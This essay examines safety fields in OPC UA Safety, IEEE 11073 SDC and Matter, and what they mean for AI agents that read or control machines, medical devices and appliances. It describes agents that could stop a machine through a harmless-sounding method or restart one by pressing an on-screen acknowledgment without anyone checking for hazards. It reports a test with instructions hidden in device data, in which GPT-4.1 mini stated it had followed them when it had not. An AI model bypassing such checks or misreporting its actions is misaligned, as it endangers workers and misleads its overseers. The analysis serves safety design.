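OPC UA Safety is a set of rules that factory engineers wrote for machines that exchange safety signals. If a message doesn't arrive in time, the receiving machine must act as though the danger were real. Internet Explorer did the opposite with privacy codes, treating a missing code as a sign that the site did nothing objectionable. OPC UA Safety is one part of OPC UA, a much larger standard whose ordinary fields are considerably weaker.

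### What the ordinary fields mean

OPC UA gives industrial equipment from different makers a common way to describe itself and exchange data. An OPC UA server, often a program on a machine's controller, presents the machine as a tree of objects. An object has variables, such as an oven's temperature, and methods, such as "start heating". Other programs, called clients, read and write the variables and call the methods. The OPC Foundation (2026) counts over 430 companion specifications, which define the names and meanings of data for particular industries and devices.

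Suppose an oven reports a temperature of 182. The server can attach a unit (degrees Celsius), a range and a status code. Under the IEC version of the standard, the status code grades the value as good, uncertain or bad. "Good" means only that the reading is reliable, so a value can be graded good even when the oven is unsafe.

`EURange` covers the values likely in normal operation, and OPC Labs' *OPC Studio User's Guide and Reference* gives scaling a bar graph as a typical use. `InstrumentRange` covers the values the instrument can return, according to Unified Automation's *NET Based OPC UA Client/Server SDK*. Neither range is a safety limit, though both are easy to mistake for one. The OPC Foundation's *5.3.2 AnalogItem VariableTypes* lists both as optional in the base type for analog values, although version 1.04 of the more specific `AnalogItemType` makes `EURange` mandatory.

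Vendors don't agree on what the ranges mean. *AnalogItemType*, a page by the industrial controller maker Beckhoff, describes both ranges as the variable's maximum range. Beckhoff also adds a setting called `WriteBehavior` for what happens when a client writes a value outside the range. If an agent writes 400 to an oven whose range ends at 250, one server might reject the value and another might pass it on.

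The IEC standard covers permissions for each role, which the server enforces. For example, a server can let an operator change a temperature setting but let a visitor only read it. Because the server checks only the login, an agent that uses the operator's login has the operator's permissions.

Each method also has an `Executable` attribute, which indicates whether it can run. In an e-book on the standard, CommSvr recommends marking a method as executable when the server can't determine this, which is the less cautious default. This default does little harm if the machine itself rejects calls it can't carry out, because the server then returns an error, but the attribute can't replace that check.

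### Functional safety and the black channel

A press that stops when someone's hand breaks a light beam depends on its control system to prevent injury. IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, grades such safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. A SIL 3 function in continuous use must average less than one dangerous failure per ten million hours.

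Ordinary network equipment has no such rating, and rebuilding every switch and cable to qualify for one would be very expensive. The black channel approach avoids this by having the two ends check for lost, repeated, reordered, delayed, corrupted or misdirected messages. Assessors then examine only the ends. A factory can send safety messages and ordinary data over the same cable, and it can replace a switch without a new safety assessment.

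OPC UA Safety applies this approach to OPC UA. The OPC Foundation publishes it as OPC 10000-15, and the IEC as IEC 62541-15. The OPC Foundation's technical paper *OPC UA Safety* (2026) traces the design to PROFIsafe, an older and widely used safety protocol. Work began in 2018 because controllers in machines from different makers had no open, vendor-independent way to exchange safety signals. For example, when a mobile robot is docked at a machine, the robot's emergency stop button may need to stop the machine too.

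### What a safety message contains

The software at the sending end is the *SafetyProvider*, and the software at the receiving end is the *SafetyConsumer*. The consumer starts each exchange. It sends a request containing its own identifier, some flags and a monitoring number, which goes up by one with every request. The provider copies the identifier and the number into its reply and adds the safety data:

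| Part of the reply | Size in bytes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Safety data | 1 to 1,500 | The values themselves, such as the state of a stop button |
| Flags | 1 | Mark test data, or tell the consumer to use substitute values |
| Source identifiers | 12 | Show which provider sent the data, its integrity level and the data's structure |
| Consumer identifier | 4 | Shows which consumer asked |
| Monitoring number | 4 | Shows which request this reply answers |
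| Checksum | 4 | Reveals corrupted data |

Only the consumer performs checks. It recalculates the reply's checksum, compares the identifiers with those an engineer configured, and compares the monitoring number with the one in its latest request. It discards a reply that fails any of these checks.

The source identifiers also catch some mismatches in what the data means. The OPC Foundation gives the example of a provider that sends three coordinates in meters to a consumer set up for inches. Both use three ordinary decimal numbers, so a simple data type check would pass. But the name of the data structure goes into the identifiers, so they don't match and the consumer rejects the data.

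A consumer set up for a high integrity level also refuses data from a provider with a lower one. To prevent a provider from sending the wrong level by accident, the standard's designers chose codes for the four levels that differ as much as possible. They also suggest leaving the codes for higher levels out of a provider's source code. This protects against mistakes but not against a dishonest manufacturer, who could add those codes.

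No checksum is perfect. At most about four in ten billion corrupted messages get past this one, so the standard also limits how many errors a consumer may tolerate. After one faulty message, the consumer can discard it and ask again. If another arrives within a set interval, the consumer switches to substitute values until someone acknowledges the fault. The interval depends on the integrity level:

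| Minimum interval between tolerated errors | Highest level allowed | Undetected errors per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | SIL 2 | Below 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 60 minutes | SIL 3 | Below 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 600 minutes | SIL 4 | Below 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |

With the 60-minute setting, a working connection has at most about one detected error per hour. Multiplying that rate by the probability that the checksum misses an error gives 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ undetected errors per hour, or about one every 285,000 years. This is 0.4% of the failure rate that IEC 61508 allows for a SIL 3 function, leaving the rest for sensors, controllers and motors.

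### A stop signal that arrives late

Consider a press that receives the state of a stop button from another machine. The value 1 means that the press may run, and 0 means that it must stop. Engineers have set the consumer's timeout to 100 milliseconds, and the consumer runs every 20 milliseconds. In the worst case, events go like this:

- **0 ms:** The consumer sends request 500 and starts its timer. The provider finds the button unpressed and prepares a reply containing 1. Immediately afterwards, a worker presses the button.
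- **99 ms:** The reply arrives just in time. The press keeps running, and the consumer sends request 501 and restarts its timer.
- **199 ms:** The reply to request 501, which contains the stop signal, is stuck somewhere in the network. The consumer checks its timer just before the timer runs out.
- **219 ms:** The consumer runs again, finds that the time is up and replaces the data with zeros. The press begins to stop.

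The general formula is twice the timeout plus one consumer cycle, which here gives a limit of 220 milliseconds. A part moving at one meter per second would travel 22 centimeters in that time, before braking began. If the delayed reply arrives after the consumer has sent request 502, its number no longer matches, so the consumer ignores it.

The zeros are *fail-safe substitute values*. They work here because the engineers chose 0 to mean "stop". Zero would be a bad command for a cooling fan, so the standard lets an application use other values whenever the consumer signals that substitution is active.

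By default, the press stays stopped after a timeout until an operator acknowledges the fault. Engineers can turn off the acknowledgment requirement if an automatic restart is safe, but not for repeated corrupted or misdirected messages. Under the standard, the operator is meant to be a person responsible for checking the installation. The standard suggests an on-screen prompt to look for obstacles before pressing a green button.

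The timeout has to be longer than the normal delays in the network and at both ends, or the press will stop needlessly. But longer timeouts are more dangerous. Raising this one to 500 milliseconds would prevent many needless stops but extend the worst case to 1,020 milliseconds, enough time for the part to travel more than a meter. A factory that loses money at every stop has a reason to choose the longer timeout. The protocol enforces whatever timeout it receives, so someone still has to calculate it honestly.

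### Who has to comply, and who checks

OPC UA Safety is optional because other safety protocols exist. A manufacturer that uses it must build the safety layer according to IEC 61508 and put it only in safety devices. It must also supply a safety manual that covers installation, testing, maintenance, the connection's failure rate, and how to calculate the response time and assign identifiers. The manual must warn customers about frequent acknowledgments, meaning more than one a day at SIL 2 or SIL 3, because repeatedly pressing the acknowledgment button without looking for the cause may be unsafe.

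TÜV Süd, a German testing company, evaluated the OPC UA Safety specification in 2019. In November 2025, a notified body, an organization authorized to assess products under EU law, certified the official tool for testing implementations. A product may claim conformance only if it meets the OPC Foundation's certification requirements; otherwise its maker may say only that it is "based on" the specification. National authorities decide whether to recognize an assessor's report, and EU machinery law adds its own requirements.

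The specification warns that a certified connection doesn't make the whole machine safe. The machine's builder must have the complete safety function assessed, including the sensor, the program and the brake.

### Why it works, and what it can't protect against

The checks guarantee only that a value came from the configured source, has the agreed structure, answers a recent request and is almost certainly uncorrupted. A laboratory can test each of these properties by delaying a message, flipping a bit or swapping two providers, but it could not test a field such as "dangerous" in the same way.

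The incentives are also better than under P3P, where websites benefited from false codes. A manufacturer whose safety connection is unreliable ends up with stopped production lines and angry customers. Most failures are visible right away because machines must react when safety messages stop arriving.

This only works where stopping is safe and not too disruptive. A press has an obvious safe state, but many tools that AI agents use don't. For example, no substitute value can make a half-completed bank transfer safe.

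The protocol also protects a value only in transit. The OPC Foundation says it provides control of communication errors "but not of errors in the end nodes themselves". If a stop button's contacts have welded together, the provider may deliver "not pressed" on time and with a correct checksum. Deliberate attacks are outside the specification's scope too. Anyone can calculate the checksum, so it can detect accidental changes to a message but not forgeries. For protection against attacks, factories have to rely on OPC UA's ordinary security and a separate threat analysis.

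A language model can't be a provider or consumer in live operation, but an agent using a permitted client can browse the providers and consumers and read their settings, including the timeout. It could learn from these that a stop might take 220 milliseconds to get through. The specification makes the settings read-only through OPC UA.

The provider's data is available through a method called `ReadSafetyData`. According to the specification, if several consumers call it at the same time, one may receive invalid replies and stop its machine. An agent with access to the server could plausibly cause such a stop by calling the method just to be thorough, since its name sounds harmless. Observers have a separate method, `ReadSafetyDiagnostics`.

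The operator's acknowledgment is a more serious problem. The consumer receives it as a single true-or-false input, which a factory can connect to a physical or on-screen button. An agent that can also operate the screen could restart the machine without anyone having checked for obstacles. The Google Web Accelerator bypassed websites' confirmation boxes in a similar way.

### Language models as OPC UA clients

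Agents connect to factories through ordinary OPC UA. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a typical foundation, in which controllers collect data and expose control points, and OPC UA links them to higher-level software. The gateway between the model and the server then mostly determines what an agent can change.

Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface*, gave language models one tool to read a variable, one to write it, and one to adjust it by an amount or a percentage. The prompt contained the list of variables and the login details. The team tested each of five models with 50 commands on a Siemens controller with four variables. OpenAI's GPT-5 models carried out 96% to 98% of the commands correctly, and two open-weight models carried out 90% correctly.

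Nine of the mistakes came mainly from missing minus signs. For example, when told to reduce a motor's speed by 10, GPT-5 increased it by 10. Qwen3 ran an instruction twice and raised the speed by 40 instead of 20. The adjusting tool isn't idempotent, so the second call raised the speed again. Writing a fixed speed twice would have done no further harm. A range check would have caught either of these errors only if the motor was already near its limit, though newer models probably make fewer of them.

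The team also counted it as an error when GPT-5 mini asked whether it had understood a command correctly. That made sense for measuring how well models execute commands, but asking for confirmation is often the right thing to do on a dangerous machine.

Hofmann and colleagues then connected a smaller model to a real machine that uses a robot arm to spray a coating onto bundles of wire. The model could start a coating run and change settings such as speed and pressure. It could also read each setting's minimum and maximum, which were stored as separate variables. The model's tools, as the team describes them, don't check new values against these limits, so the limits are only advisory unless the controller enforces them. The team mentions human approval only as something others could add.

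The gateway described in *IndustriConnect* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) has slightly more protection. It offers seven OPC UA tools through MCP, including one that writes values. An administrator can switch writing off entirely, but when it is on, every call has the same privileges, with no approval step and no secure record of who changed what. In 870 test runs on simulated equipment, including 210 with deliberate faults, the gateway returned a clear error for every faulty request.

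One of those requests was to write 70,000 over Modbus, an older industrial protocol, and the gateway rejected it because the number doesn't fit into 16 bits. That check covers only the number format, so a heater setting of 65,535 would pass even if the heater couldn't withstand it. Xavier and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and recommend permissions for each tool and human approval for safety-critical writes.

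*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that call the methods of a simulated factory with six modules around a conveyor belt. Before each decision, a separate program works out which methods are physically possible and hides the rest. For example, an agent can't try to inspect a plate that isn't in the inspection module. OPC UA's `Executable` attribute could in principle carry some of this information, but the team built its own tracker.

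They also tested what happens when a machine's report is false. In one test, a section of the belt reported that it had moved a plate when the plate had stayed put. A coordinating agent with specialist agents under it found another route in all ten runs. A single agent controlling everything succeeded in four, and agents that negotiated among themselves succeeded in five. A successful return code was therefore poor evidence that an action had happened. The agents needed to check an independent source, such as the tracked position of the plate.

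None of these three teams describes using `EURange`, role permissions or OPC UA Safety to restrain its agents. On a real machine, certified safety functions would still work whatever the agent decided. If an agent moved a robot arm while someone was interrupting a light curtain's beams, the curtain would stop the arm just as it would under any other program. The best argument for enforced limits is that they work even if the agent doesn't understand the danger or know the limits exist. But they cover only hazards for which the builder provided a safety function. For example, a light curtain can't prevent an agent from setting the spraying pressure too high and ruining a day's production.

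Commercial gateways are also appearing. FlowFuse (2026) advertises one that lets agents browse, read, query and analyze OPC UA data, and Prosys OPC's *Prosys Forge 2026.1 Released* announces an MCP interface to it. Limiting an agent to reading data removes the most direct risk, but a person may still act on its bad advice.

The OPC Foundation has so far focused on helping AI systems understand its standards. In April 2026 it announced that it would convert all its companion specifications into formats suited to language models and MCP. Its MCP server lets agents search the specifications but doesn't control machines. Holger Kenn, who leads its AI working group, said that agents need correctness and reliability "as good or better than existing engineering approaches". Better descriptions should reduce misunderstandings about what a variable means, but the announcement contains no rules about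 which values an agent may write.

Köhle and colleagues suggest an alternative that fits existing safety practice better. An agent would write a production program and test it in simulation, and an engineer would approve it before it ran on real equipment. The agent could no longer improvise around a broken conveyor belt, but the engineer could inspect a fixed program in advance, which isn't possible when an agent chooses each command as it goes.

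## Medical devices: safety classes in the IEEE 11073 SDC standard

Service-oriented Device Connectivity (SDC), a family of medical device standards within IEEE 11073, lets manufacturers state what clinical use each item published by a device is fit for. This matters because a patient monitor can send an accurate heart rate on time to a program that shouldn't use it to choose a drug dose. OPC UA Safety has no field for such a restriction.

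### How a device describes itself

SDC lets devices from different manufacturers exchange data and commands in operating rooms and intensive care units. It grew out of OR.NET, a German research project that ran from 2012 to 2016, according to *Integrating machine-readable user interface requirements into open networked operating rooms*. Hospitals can use it to combine devices from several makers instead of buying a whole operating room from one, an advantage that Wickel, Vossel and colleagues (2023) stress in *Integration of a surgical robotic arm to the connected operating room*.

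A device that offers information is a *provider*, and a device or program that uses it is a *consumer*. The provider publishes a description of itself as a four-level tree, from the whole device down to individual measurements. Each entry has a unique text label, called a handle, that links it to its current state. For example, *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (Gerlach and Fischer, 2026) simulates a monitor whose heart rate entry has the handle `metric.hr`, a code from a shared medical vocabulary and the unit beats per minute. A separate alarm entry points to the same handle and reports a medium-priority alarm, because the current heart rate of 148 is above the simulation's threshold of 125.

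The description also covers context, such as the patient and location, and the operations other devices may request, such as changing a ventilator's oxygen concentration. A consumer can read values, subscribe to changes and request adjustments that the provider permits. The standard seems to describe commands less fully than measurements. Someone asked in its issue tracker, SourceForge's *SafetyClassification responsibility*, whether the arguments of a remote command need technical ranges or allowed values, which suggests that the standard had no way to specify them.

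### The four safety classes

The part of the standard that defines these descriptions, IEEE 11073-10207, includes a field named `SafetyClassification`. HL7's *Point-of-Care Device Implementation Guide*, from an organization that writes standards for health data, gives its four values:

| Code | Name | What the manufacturer intends |
|---|---|---|
| `Inf` | Informational | Information only, with no use in clinical functions |
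| `MedA` | Medical Class A | General display for monitoring patients and devices, but not as the sole basis for diagnosis or treatment |
| `MedB` | Medical Class B | A specific clinical use that could result in nonserious injury |
| `MedC` | Medical Class C | A specific clinical use that could result in serious injury |

A clinical function is any function with a medical purpose, including monitoring, diagnosis and treatment.

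Suppose a ventilator's manufacturer declares airway pressure as `MedA`. A dashboard may show the pressure beside other readings, and a doctor may take it into account. Software that changed the ventilator's settings based on that value alone would go beyond the declared use. A `MedC` declaration could cover such software, but only if the manufacturer had considered automatic control. The code doesn't specify which use the manufacturer considered, so the software's developer has to find it in the manufacturer's documentation. An agent that reads only `MedC` can infer only that the manufacturer analyzed some serious use.

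The classes grade how far a consumer may rely on the information. They are also easy to misread as a danger scale, because "informational" sounds harmless and "could result in serious injury" sounds like a warning to stay away. `Inf` data is the least suitable for a medical decision, and one comment in the issue tracker explains that `Inf` means a component or measurement has no intended medical use. An agent that misread the classes this way would treat `Inf` data as the safest to use.

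The safety class is advisory and, like HTTP's safe methods, does more to assign responsibility for harm than to prevent it. The definitions of the three medical classes make any departure from the intended use the "sole responsibility" of the consumer, but they don't require the provider to withhold data from a consumer that misuses it.

Manufacturers set the class themselves, as websites did with their P3P codes, but their incentives are different. A manufacturer that declares `MedB` or `MedC` states that it has specified a clinical use and considered the injuries that might result. It is easier to declare a low class and leave the risk to the maker of the system that consumes the data. This is cautious, but if manufacturers did it routinely, developers would find little data they could use as intended and might start ignoring the field.

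### Who is responsible when devices work together

Medical-device law requires each manufacturer to manage the risks of its own product in its intended use, and manufacturers commonly follow the risk-management standard ISO 14971. Managing these risks becomes difficult when a hospital connects devices that their makers never tested together. For example, the maker of a monitor can't foresee every program that will use the heart rate it reports.

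The 11073-10700 series divides up the work. In the base standard, ISO/IEEE (2024) warn that implementing the communication protocol isn't enough to show that the combined system is safe. They assign responsibilities as follows:

- The provider's maker specifies what its device is meant to contribute, such as a heart rate measurement.
- The consumer's maker specifies the complete function, such as a remote display, and what that function needs from the provider.
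- The system's owner, typically the hospital, integrates the products.
- An administrator operates and maintains the result.

The hospital and the administrator also take on duties set out in the products' documentation, for instance on network bandwidth. Manufacturers can rely on each other's products to behave in certain ways if those products conform to the series. A provider can also restrict access to its services depending on which of these standards a consumer meets. This enforces a limit on which products may connect, but it can't control what a conforming product does with the data afterwards.

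Conforming to the standard can help a manufacturer show that it complies with the law, but it is not the same as legal compliance. Listed uses of the European edition, ISO/IEEE (2025), include giving regulators evidence of risk management and writing contracts that divide responsibility among vendors.

Clock accuracy is a practical example of the division. HL7 and IHE's *Service-oriented Device Point-of-care Interoperability (SDPi)* (2026), a detailed guide to building SDC products, requires a provider to publish the accuracy of its clock, which may drift if the provider loses contact with the time server. The consumer's maker has to consider this risk and decide how much inaccuracy the consumer's function can tolerate. The consumer may disconnect when the provider's clock is no longer accurate enough. With a common synchronization protocol, two devices' clocks can in the worst case differ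 by more than eight and a half minutes before either makes an abrupt correction. With errors that large, a record could show a patient's reaction to a drug before the drug was given.

HL7 and IHE also distinguish alarm messages that a hospital can rely on from those it can't. A hallway display or one-way pager may repeat an alarm, but it doesn't confirm receipt, so staff need another system to alert them. In a distributed alarm system, such as a central monitoring station, each receiving device confirms that it has received the alarm and is now responsible for it. A communication failure must trigger its own alarm, much as a missing message stops a press under OPC UA Safety.

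A correct value with the right safety class can still reach the wrong device. *Safe and usable ensemble formation for networked medical devices* describes the danger of linking an infusion pump or operating table to the wrong control unit. This mistake becomes more likely when wireless connections reach beyond one operating room. Before devices carry out a joint function, they therefore have to establish that they belong together, using information such as the patient's identity and the devices' location.

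The rules for commands are the least developed. The standard for exchanging measurements, 11073-10701, already allows for partly automated therapy, such as changing settings based on received measurements (ISO/IEEE, 2024). HL7 and IHE plan a profile for external control that would cover anything from triggering a blood pressure reading to adjusting the dose rate of an infusion pump. But in the May 2026 version they deferred the necessary transactions to a later release, and the standard on responsibilities for control, 11073-10703, was still an unpublished draft. SDC devices can already accept commands, although the rules on who is responsible for them are unfinished.

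### A gateway that withholds commands

Gerlach and Fischer, at the University of Lübeck, built a gateway that connects SDC devices to AI agents through MCP. In September 2026 they reported on a prototype that lets a language model read device data and propose changes, but never sends a command to a device.

The gateway is both an SDC consumer and an MCP server. It publishes each device's measurements, alarms and context as MCP *resources*, which AI applications can read. For a few operations, it also offers tools that perform a dry run. For example, a model can call `prepare_set_fio2` to propose setting a ventilator's oxygen concentration to 45%. The gateway checks the format, the target device, the age of the data, the applicable policy and whether the value is between 21% and 100%. If all checks pass, it reports that it has accepted the dry run and that nothing has happened on the ventilator.

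A proposal can then go to a person for approval. The gateway ties the proposal to one version of the device's state, so it becomes invalid if the state changes before the person decides. Approval only creates a record and does not cause the gateway to send anything.

Several separate barriers enforce this. The gateway rejects any configuration that would enable writing. The component that communicates with devices can discover them and read their state, but has no function for operating them. The dry-run tools can only return results indicating that nothing was executed.

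Gerlach and Fischer state formally that every request *q* an agent can make should trigger zero device commands, written *W(q)* = 0, and leave each device's state unchanged. They tested the second condition only while nothing else was changing the simulated devices, because a real patient's heart rate may change during a read. In a test covering twelve resources and seven tool calls, a counter recorded no attempted commands and the devices' states did not change.

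As intended, the gateway also rejected a proposal based on a reading older than the five-second limit and another based on a sensor reading marked invalid. In these cases the metadata did help to enforce a limit, because ordinary software read it and applied a fixed rule without relying on a model's judgment. However, this protection depends on the quality of the metadata. A recent timestamp doesn't prove that the sensor is working or attached to the right patient.

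### What explicit metadata improved

To find out how well models understood the resources, Gerlach and Fischer tested GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model completed 28 tasks three times, for a total of 420 answers. The tasks included:

- identifying simultaneous alarms on a monitor and a ventilator
- choosing between two devices of the same type
- ignoring instructions hidden in the data
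- declining to interpret an unknown measurement code
- recognizing invalid readings, such as a reassuring oxygen saturation of 98% that the device had marked as invalid

The models gave 414 correct answers, or 98.6%. Three models made no errors, and GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS made three each. No model missed an active alarm or made an unsafe recommendation. But a conventional program with no language model also completed all 28 tasks correctly, so the results don't justify using a model for such simple questions. The argument for using an agent depends on how well it handles more flexible requests, which the study did not measure.

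In these runs, the resources included explicit metadata from a mapping document that Gerlach and Fischer wrote for the gateway. It links each device code to details such as a standard name, a unit and an access rule. The document's own `safety_class` field, which is separate from SDC's `SafetyClassification`, has the value "informational" for heart rate. Under the SDC definitions, a heart rate that staff use to monitor a patient would need at least `MedA`.

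The team then gave GPT-4.1 mini the same tasks with less help:

| What the model received | Correct answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw device data | 63 of 84 | 75.0% |
| Generic MCP resources | 75 of 84 | 89.3% |
| MCP resources with explicit metadata | 81 of 84 | 96.4% |

Much of the difference between the first two rows comes from missing addresses, not medical meaning. Some tasks asked for a resource's address, but the raw data came without a list of addresses, so the model invented 15.

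The last two rows differ by six answers (two tasks, each repeated three times), and the metadata accounts for the difference. In all six, the model using generic resources had identified the right alarms but had written names such as "High Heart Rate" or "heart rate" where the grader required `heart_rate`. The metadata supplied the exact name, which matters when another program has to process the answer, though a nurse would have understood either version. The metadata also made the text that the model had to read about 45% longer.

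In each of the six errors that remained in the main test, the model's answer contradicted itself. All three times, GPT-OSS wrote that no alarms were active but set the field `active_alarm` to true. A program that read only the field would have reported a false alarm. GPT-4.1 mini did not follow an instruction hidden in the data and gave the correct address, but stated each time that it had followed the instruction. Better metadata did not prevent this second error, which appeared in all three versions of the test. All five models are small or fairly old by late 2026 standards, and newer ones would probably make fewer such mistakes.

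Neither these errors nor the 21 wrong answers GPT-4.1 mini gave when working from raw data could have changed a ventilator's settings, because the gateway had no way to send the command. Metadata made the model's reports more accurate, but the protection against unwanted commands came entirely from the gateway and did not depend on how well the model understood the data.

Accurate reports still matter, because a clinician may act on a misleading summary and no gateway can block that. SDC's definitions would make the gateway, as the consumer, responsible for any use of the data beyond the declared safety class. This would put the gateway's maker in an awkward position, because it can't predict what a model will output from the data or how a clinician will act on that output.

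### What the simulation leaves open

Gerlach and Fischer built the gateway without the ability to send commands, so the absence of commands in their tests shows only that it worked as designed in the cases they tried. The tests don't prove that no sequence of requests could ever get a command through, and the study assumes that nobody has tampered with the gateway's code or the computer it runs on.

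The team used no physical devices, hospital network or patient data, and no clinicians tried the system. The alarms and faults came from prepared sequences rather than a continuous stream from working equipment. In a hospital, messages may arrive late or be lost when a device reconnects, and staff may silence an alarm while the agent is still summarizing it.

Limited metadata coverage would be another obstacle. When the gateway read device descriptions through the actual SDC protocol, it recognized seven of eleven measurements from software providers built with the same Python library. It recognized none of eleven from an independently developed Java provider, whose example device used generic codes. The gateway correctly labeled the rest as unknown, but an agent can do little with such measurements. Someone would have to write and check a mapping for each kind of device, and the gateway's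 automatic checks can't verify that a clinical label is medically correct.

Gerlach and Fischer propose testing the gateway in read-only form on real SDC networks before asking clinicians to evaluate the approval process. Sending commands would be a separate project, requiring verified identities, narrowly delegated authority and a check after each operation that the device had done what the person approved. The prototype records the approver's identity without verifying it, which is harmless only because approval has no effect.

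## Matter: what household devices tell the software that controls them

Gerlach and Fischer could leave commands out of their hospital gateway because reading a patient's monitors is useful on its own. People buy smart-home devices mostly to control them, so household software has to work out which commands are safe to send. In Matter, a few dangerous appliances have no command to start them, but most other devices publish what they can do and leave the controller to judge the risk.

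### How a device describes itself

A Matter device appears on the network as a *node*, which contains numbered *endpoints*, one for each function. Each endpoint contains *clusters* of related attributes (stored values), commands and events. Nordic Semiconductor's developer guide, *Matter Data Model and device types*, uses a door lock as its example. Endpoint 0 holds the clusters for setting up and administering the device, and endpoint 1 is the lock itself. Its DoorLock cluster has an attribute for the lock's state, commands such as `LockDoor` and `UnlockDoor`, and an event that records a jammed lock or too many wrong PIN codes.

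Project CHIP's *Matter Clusters Implementation Status* (2026) listed 159 clusters in June. The Connectivity Standards Alliance keeps products consistent by defining *device types*, which are lists of the clusters and features an endpoint must have.

A controller, such as a phone app or a hub, starts by reading each endpoint's Descriptor cluster, which lists the endpoint's device types and any other endpoints that belong to it. In an example from the Connectivity Standards Alliance, an oven's description lists a top cabinet, a bottom cabinet and a cooktop, and the cooktop's lists a left and a right cook surface. The controller can then look up what each device type supports.

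An AI assistant that works through a platform like Home Assistant uses the platform's tools instead of accessing Matter clusters directly, so it receives a Matter safety field only if the platform passes it on.

### Appliances that software can only switch off

The basic commands in the On/Off cluster are `On`, `Off` and `Toggle`. According to the specification text in matter.js, a device with the *OffOnly* feature must support `Off` and must not support the other two, because some devices can't be turned on through this cluster "due to regulatory requirements".

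The July 2025 version of the Alliance's device library makes OffOnly mandatory for cooktops and for individual cook surfaces that have the On/Off cluster. According to the library, some regions have strict rules for non-induction cooktops, and software may only switch the whole appliance off remotely and read its temperature setting. Regulators allow this in case someone leaves home with the cooktop on. Software may not switch off individual burners, so a gas cooktop in such a region appears to the controller as one appliance with no controllable surfaces.

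With OffOnly, a controller can see that the cooktop has no `On` command, and the cooktop won't carry one out if an agent sends it anyway. This protection doesn't depend on the agent knowing anything about fires.

But OffOnly restricts only switching. A cook surface can also have a Temperature Control cluster, which uses levels such as "low" and "high" instead of degrees. According to the library, this is because a person is usually managing the food's temperature. Where local rules permit, software could presumably turn up the heat on a surface that someone has already switched on.

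The rule for ovens is looser. The library notes that regional restrictions and safety regulations may limit remote access, but it doesn't name the regulations. It allows manufacturers to leave out commands or make settings read-only, so two ovens of the same device type may accept different commands, and a controller has to check each oven.

The device library has no rule about starting laundry dryers remotely, although a dryer can also start a fire in an empty house. If a country restricts remote starting, the manufacturer has to deal with this without help from the library. The library also leaves each manufacturer to define a water valve's "safe state" and names no field for publishing it. It does strongly recommend updating a valve's software only while the valve is closed, so that it doesn't get stuck open.

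### Alarms and stand-in values

tom-code's *Module smoke_co_alarm*, a software library generated from Matter's data files, lists 14 attributes (data fields) and one command for smoke and carbon monoxide alarms. The attributes cover smoke, carbon monoxide, battery trouble, hardware faults, expiry and whether someone has muted the alarm. The command requests a self-test, so an agent can find out that an alarm is muted but has no command to mute it.

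One attribute summarizes the alarm's condition. If several conditions apply at once, this attribute contains only the highest-priority one, according to matter.js. A program that reads only the summary may therefore miss a carbon monoxide warning while a smoke alarm is active.

Some appliances also report values that nobody measured. When a dryer, dishwasher or room air conditioner receives `Off`, it may enter a "dead front" state, in which actual readings can be unavailable and the appliance may substitute "best-effort" values. For an air conditioner's room temperature, the device library recommends an empty value, which a program can recognize as missing. For a dryer's error field, it recommends "No Error", so an agent that checks a switched-off dryer can't tell whether that value is an actual reading or a substitute. An empty value would have been more cautious for the error field too.

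### What Matter 1.6 changed

The Connectivity Standards Alliance announced in June 2026 that Matter 1.6 improves how devices communicate "capabilities, operational states, and safety information". The clearest gain is for smoke and carbon monoxide alarms, which can now report that someone has removed them from their installed position. Matterbridge's *Matter 1.6.0* also lists a new "inoperative" state for these alarms among the changes since version 1.5.1. Without such fields, a controller might be unable to distinguish an alarm lying in a drawer from one on the ceiling.

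Security sensors can now share a history of their events. Matterbridge lists two further changes relevant to safety:

- Leak and freeze detectors must support an event for changes in their state.
- Compartments that heat or cool food, such as those in ovens and refrigerators, can have a new temperature alarm.

Devices can now communicate "operational limits", and the closest match in Matterbridge's list is an extended set of fields called `CapabilityMinimaStruct`. According to Google's *BasicInformationTrait.CapabilityMinimaStruct*, these fields include how many secure sessions, subscriptions and simultaneous commands a device supports. A controller can use them to avoid overloading a device with messages, but they don't limit temperature or running time, so they don't help an agent decide whether to leave a heater running. Matterbridge lists no changes to the On/Off cluster or to smart plugs.

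Platforms have been slow to adopt earlier Matter releases. In July, Wilmot (2026), in *Homey just became one of the few smart home platforms certified*, reported that Homey was certified for Matter 1.5, eight months after that version came out. Apple Home still lacked some features from version 1.4, published in November 2024, according to MacRumors' *Matter 1.6 Announced With NFC Setup, Cross-Ecosystem Device Sharing, and Smarter Thermostats* (2026).

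### A lamp and a heater on identical plugs

Suppose someone buys two identical smart plugs and connects a reading lamp to one and a space heater to the other. Both appliances have mechanical switches, which the owner leaves on. An AI assistant then turns on each plug:

| | Plug with lamp | Plug with heater |
|---|---|---|
| Device type | On/Off Plug-in Unit | On/Off Plug-in Unit |
| Required clusters | Identify, Groups, Scenes Management, On/Off | Identify, Groups, Scenes Management, On/Off |
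| State before | Off | Off |
| Command | `On` | `On` |
| Information sent with the command | None | None |
| State afterwards | On | On |
| Physical effect | A bulb lights up | A heating element gets hot |

The two messages are the same except for the address. The plugs' replies are also the same, because a plug reports whether it is supplying power and has no information about what is using it.

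The owner may have named one plug "bedroom heater", which is probably the most useful safety information the assistant has. But the name stays with the plug, so if the owner later swaps the heater with the reading lamp on another plug, a request to turn on the lamp will start the heater.

Matter's requirements for smart plugs seem to have been written with lamps in mind. Nordic Semiconductor reproduces a description in which a smart plug can have "a non-communicating light attached to it". The device library requires every smart plug to support the Lighting feature, and the Connectivity Standards Alliance data file for the On/Off cluster rules out combining Lighting with OffOnly. A manufacturer therefore can't sell a standard Matter smart plug that software can switch off but not on, even if the plug is meant for heaters.

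A command meant for lights can also switch on a heater by accident. The library recommends that plugs accept certain dimming commands so that they work well in a group with dimmable lights. If the owner has put the heater's plug in such a group, a command that brightens the lights may start the heater.

Matter's access grants don't solve this problem, because the On/Off cluster requires the same "operate" privilege for `On` and `Off`. Software allowed to switch the heater off is therefore also allowed to switch it on.

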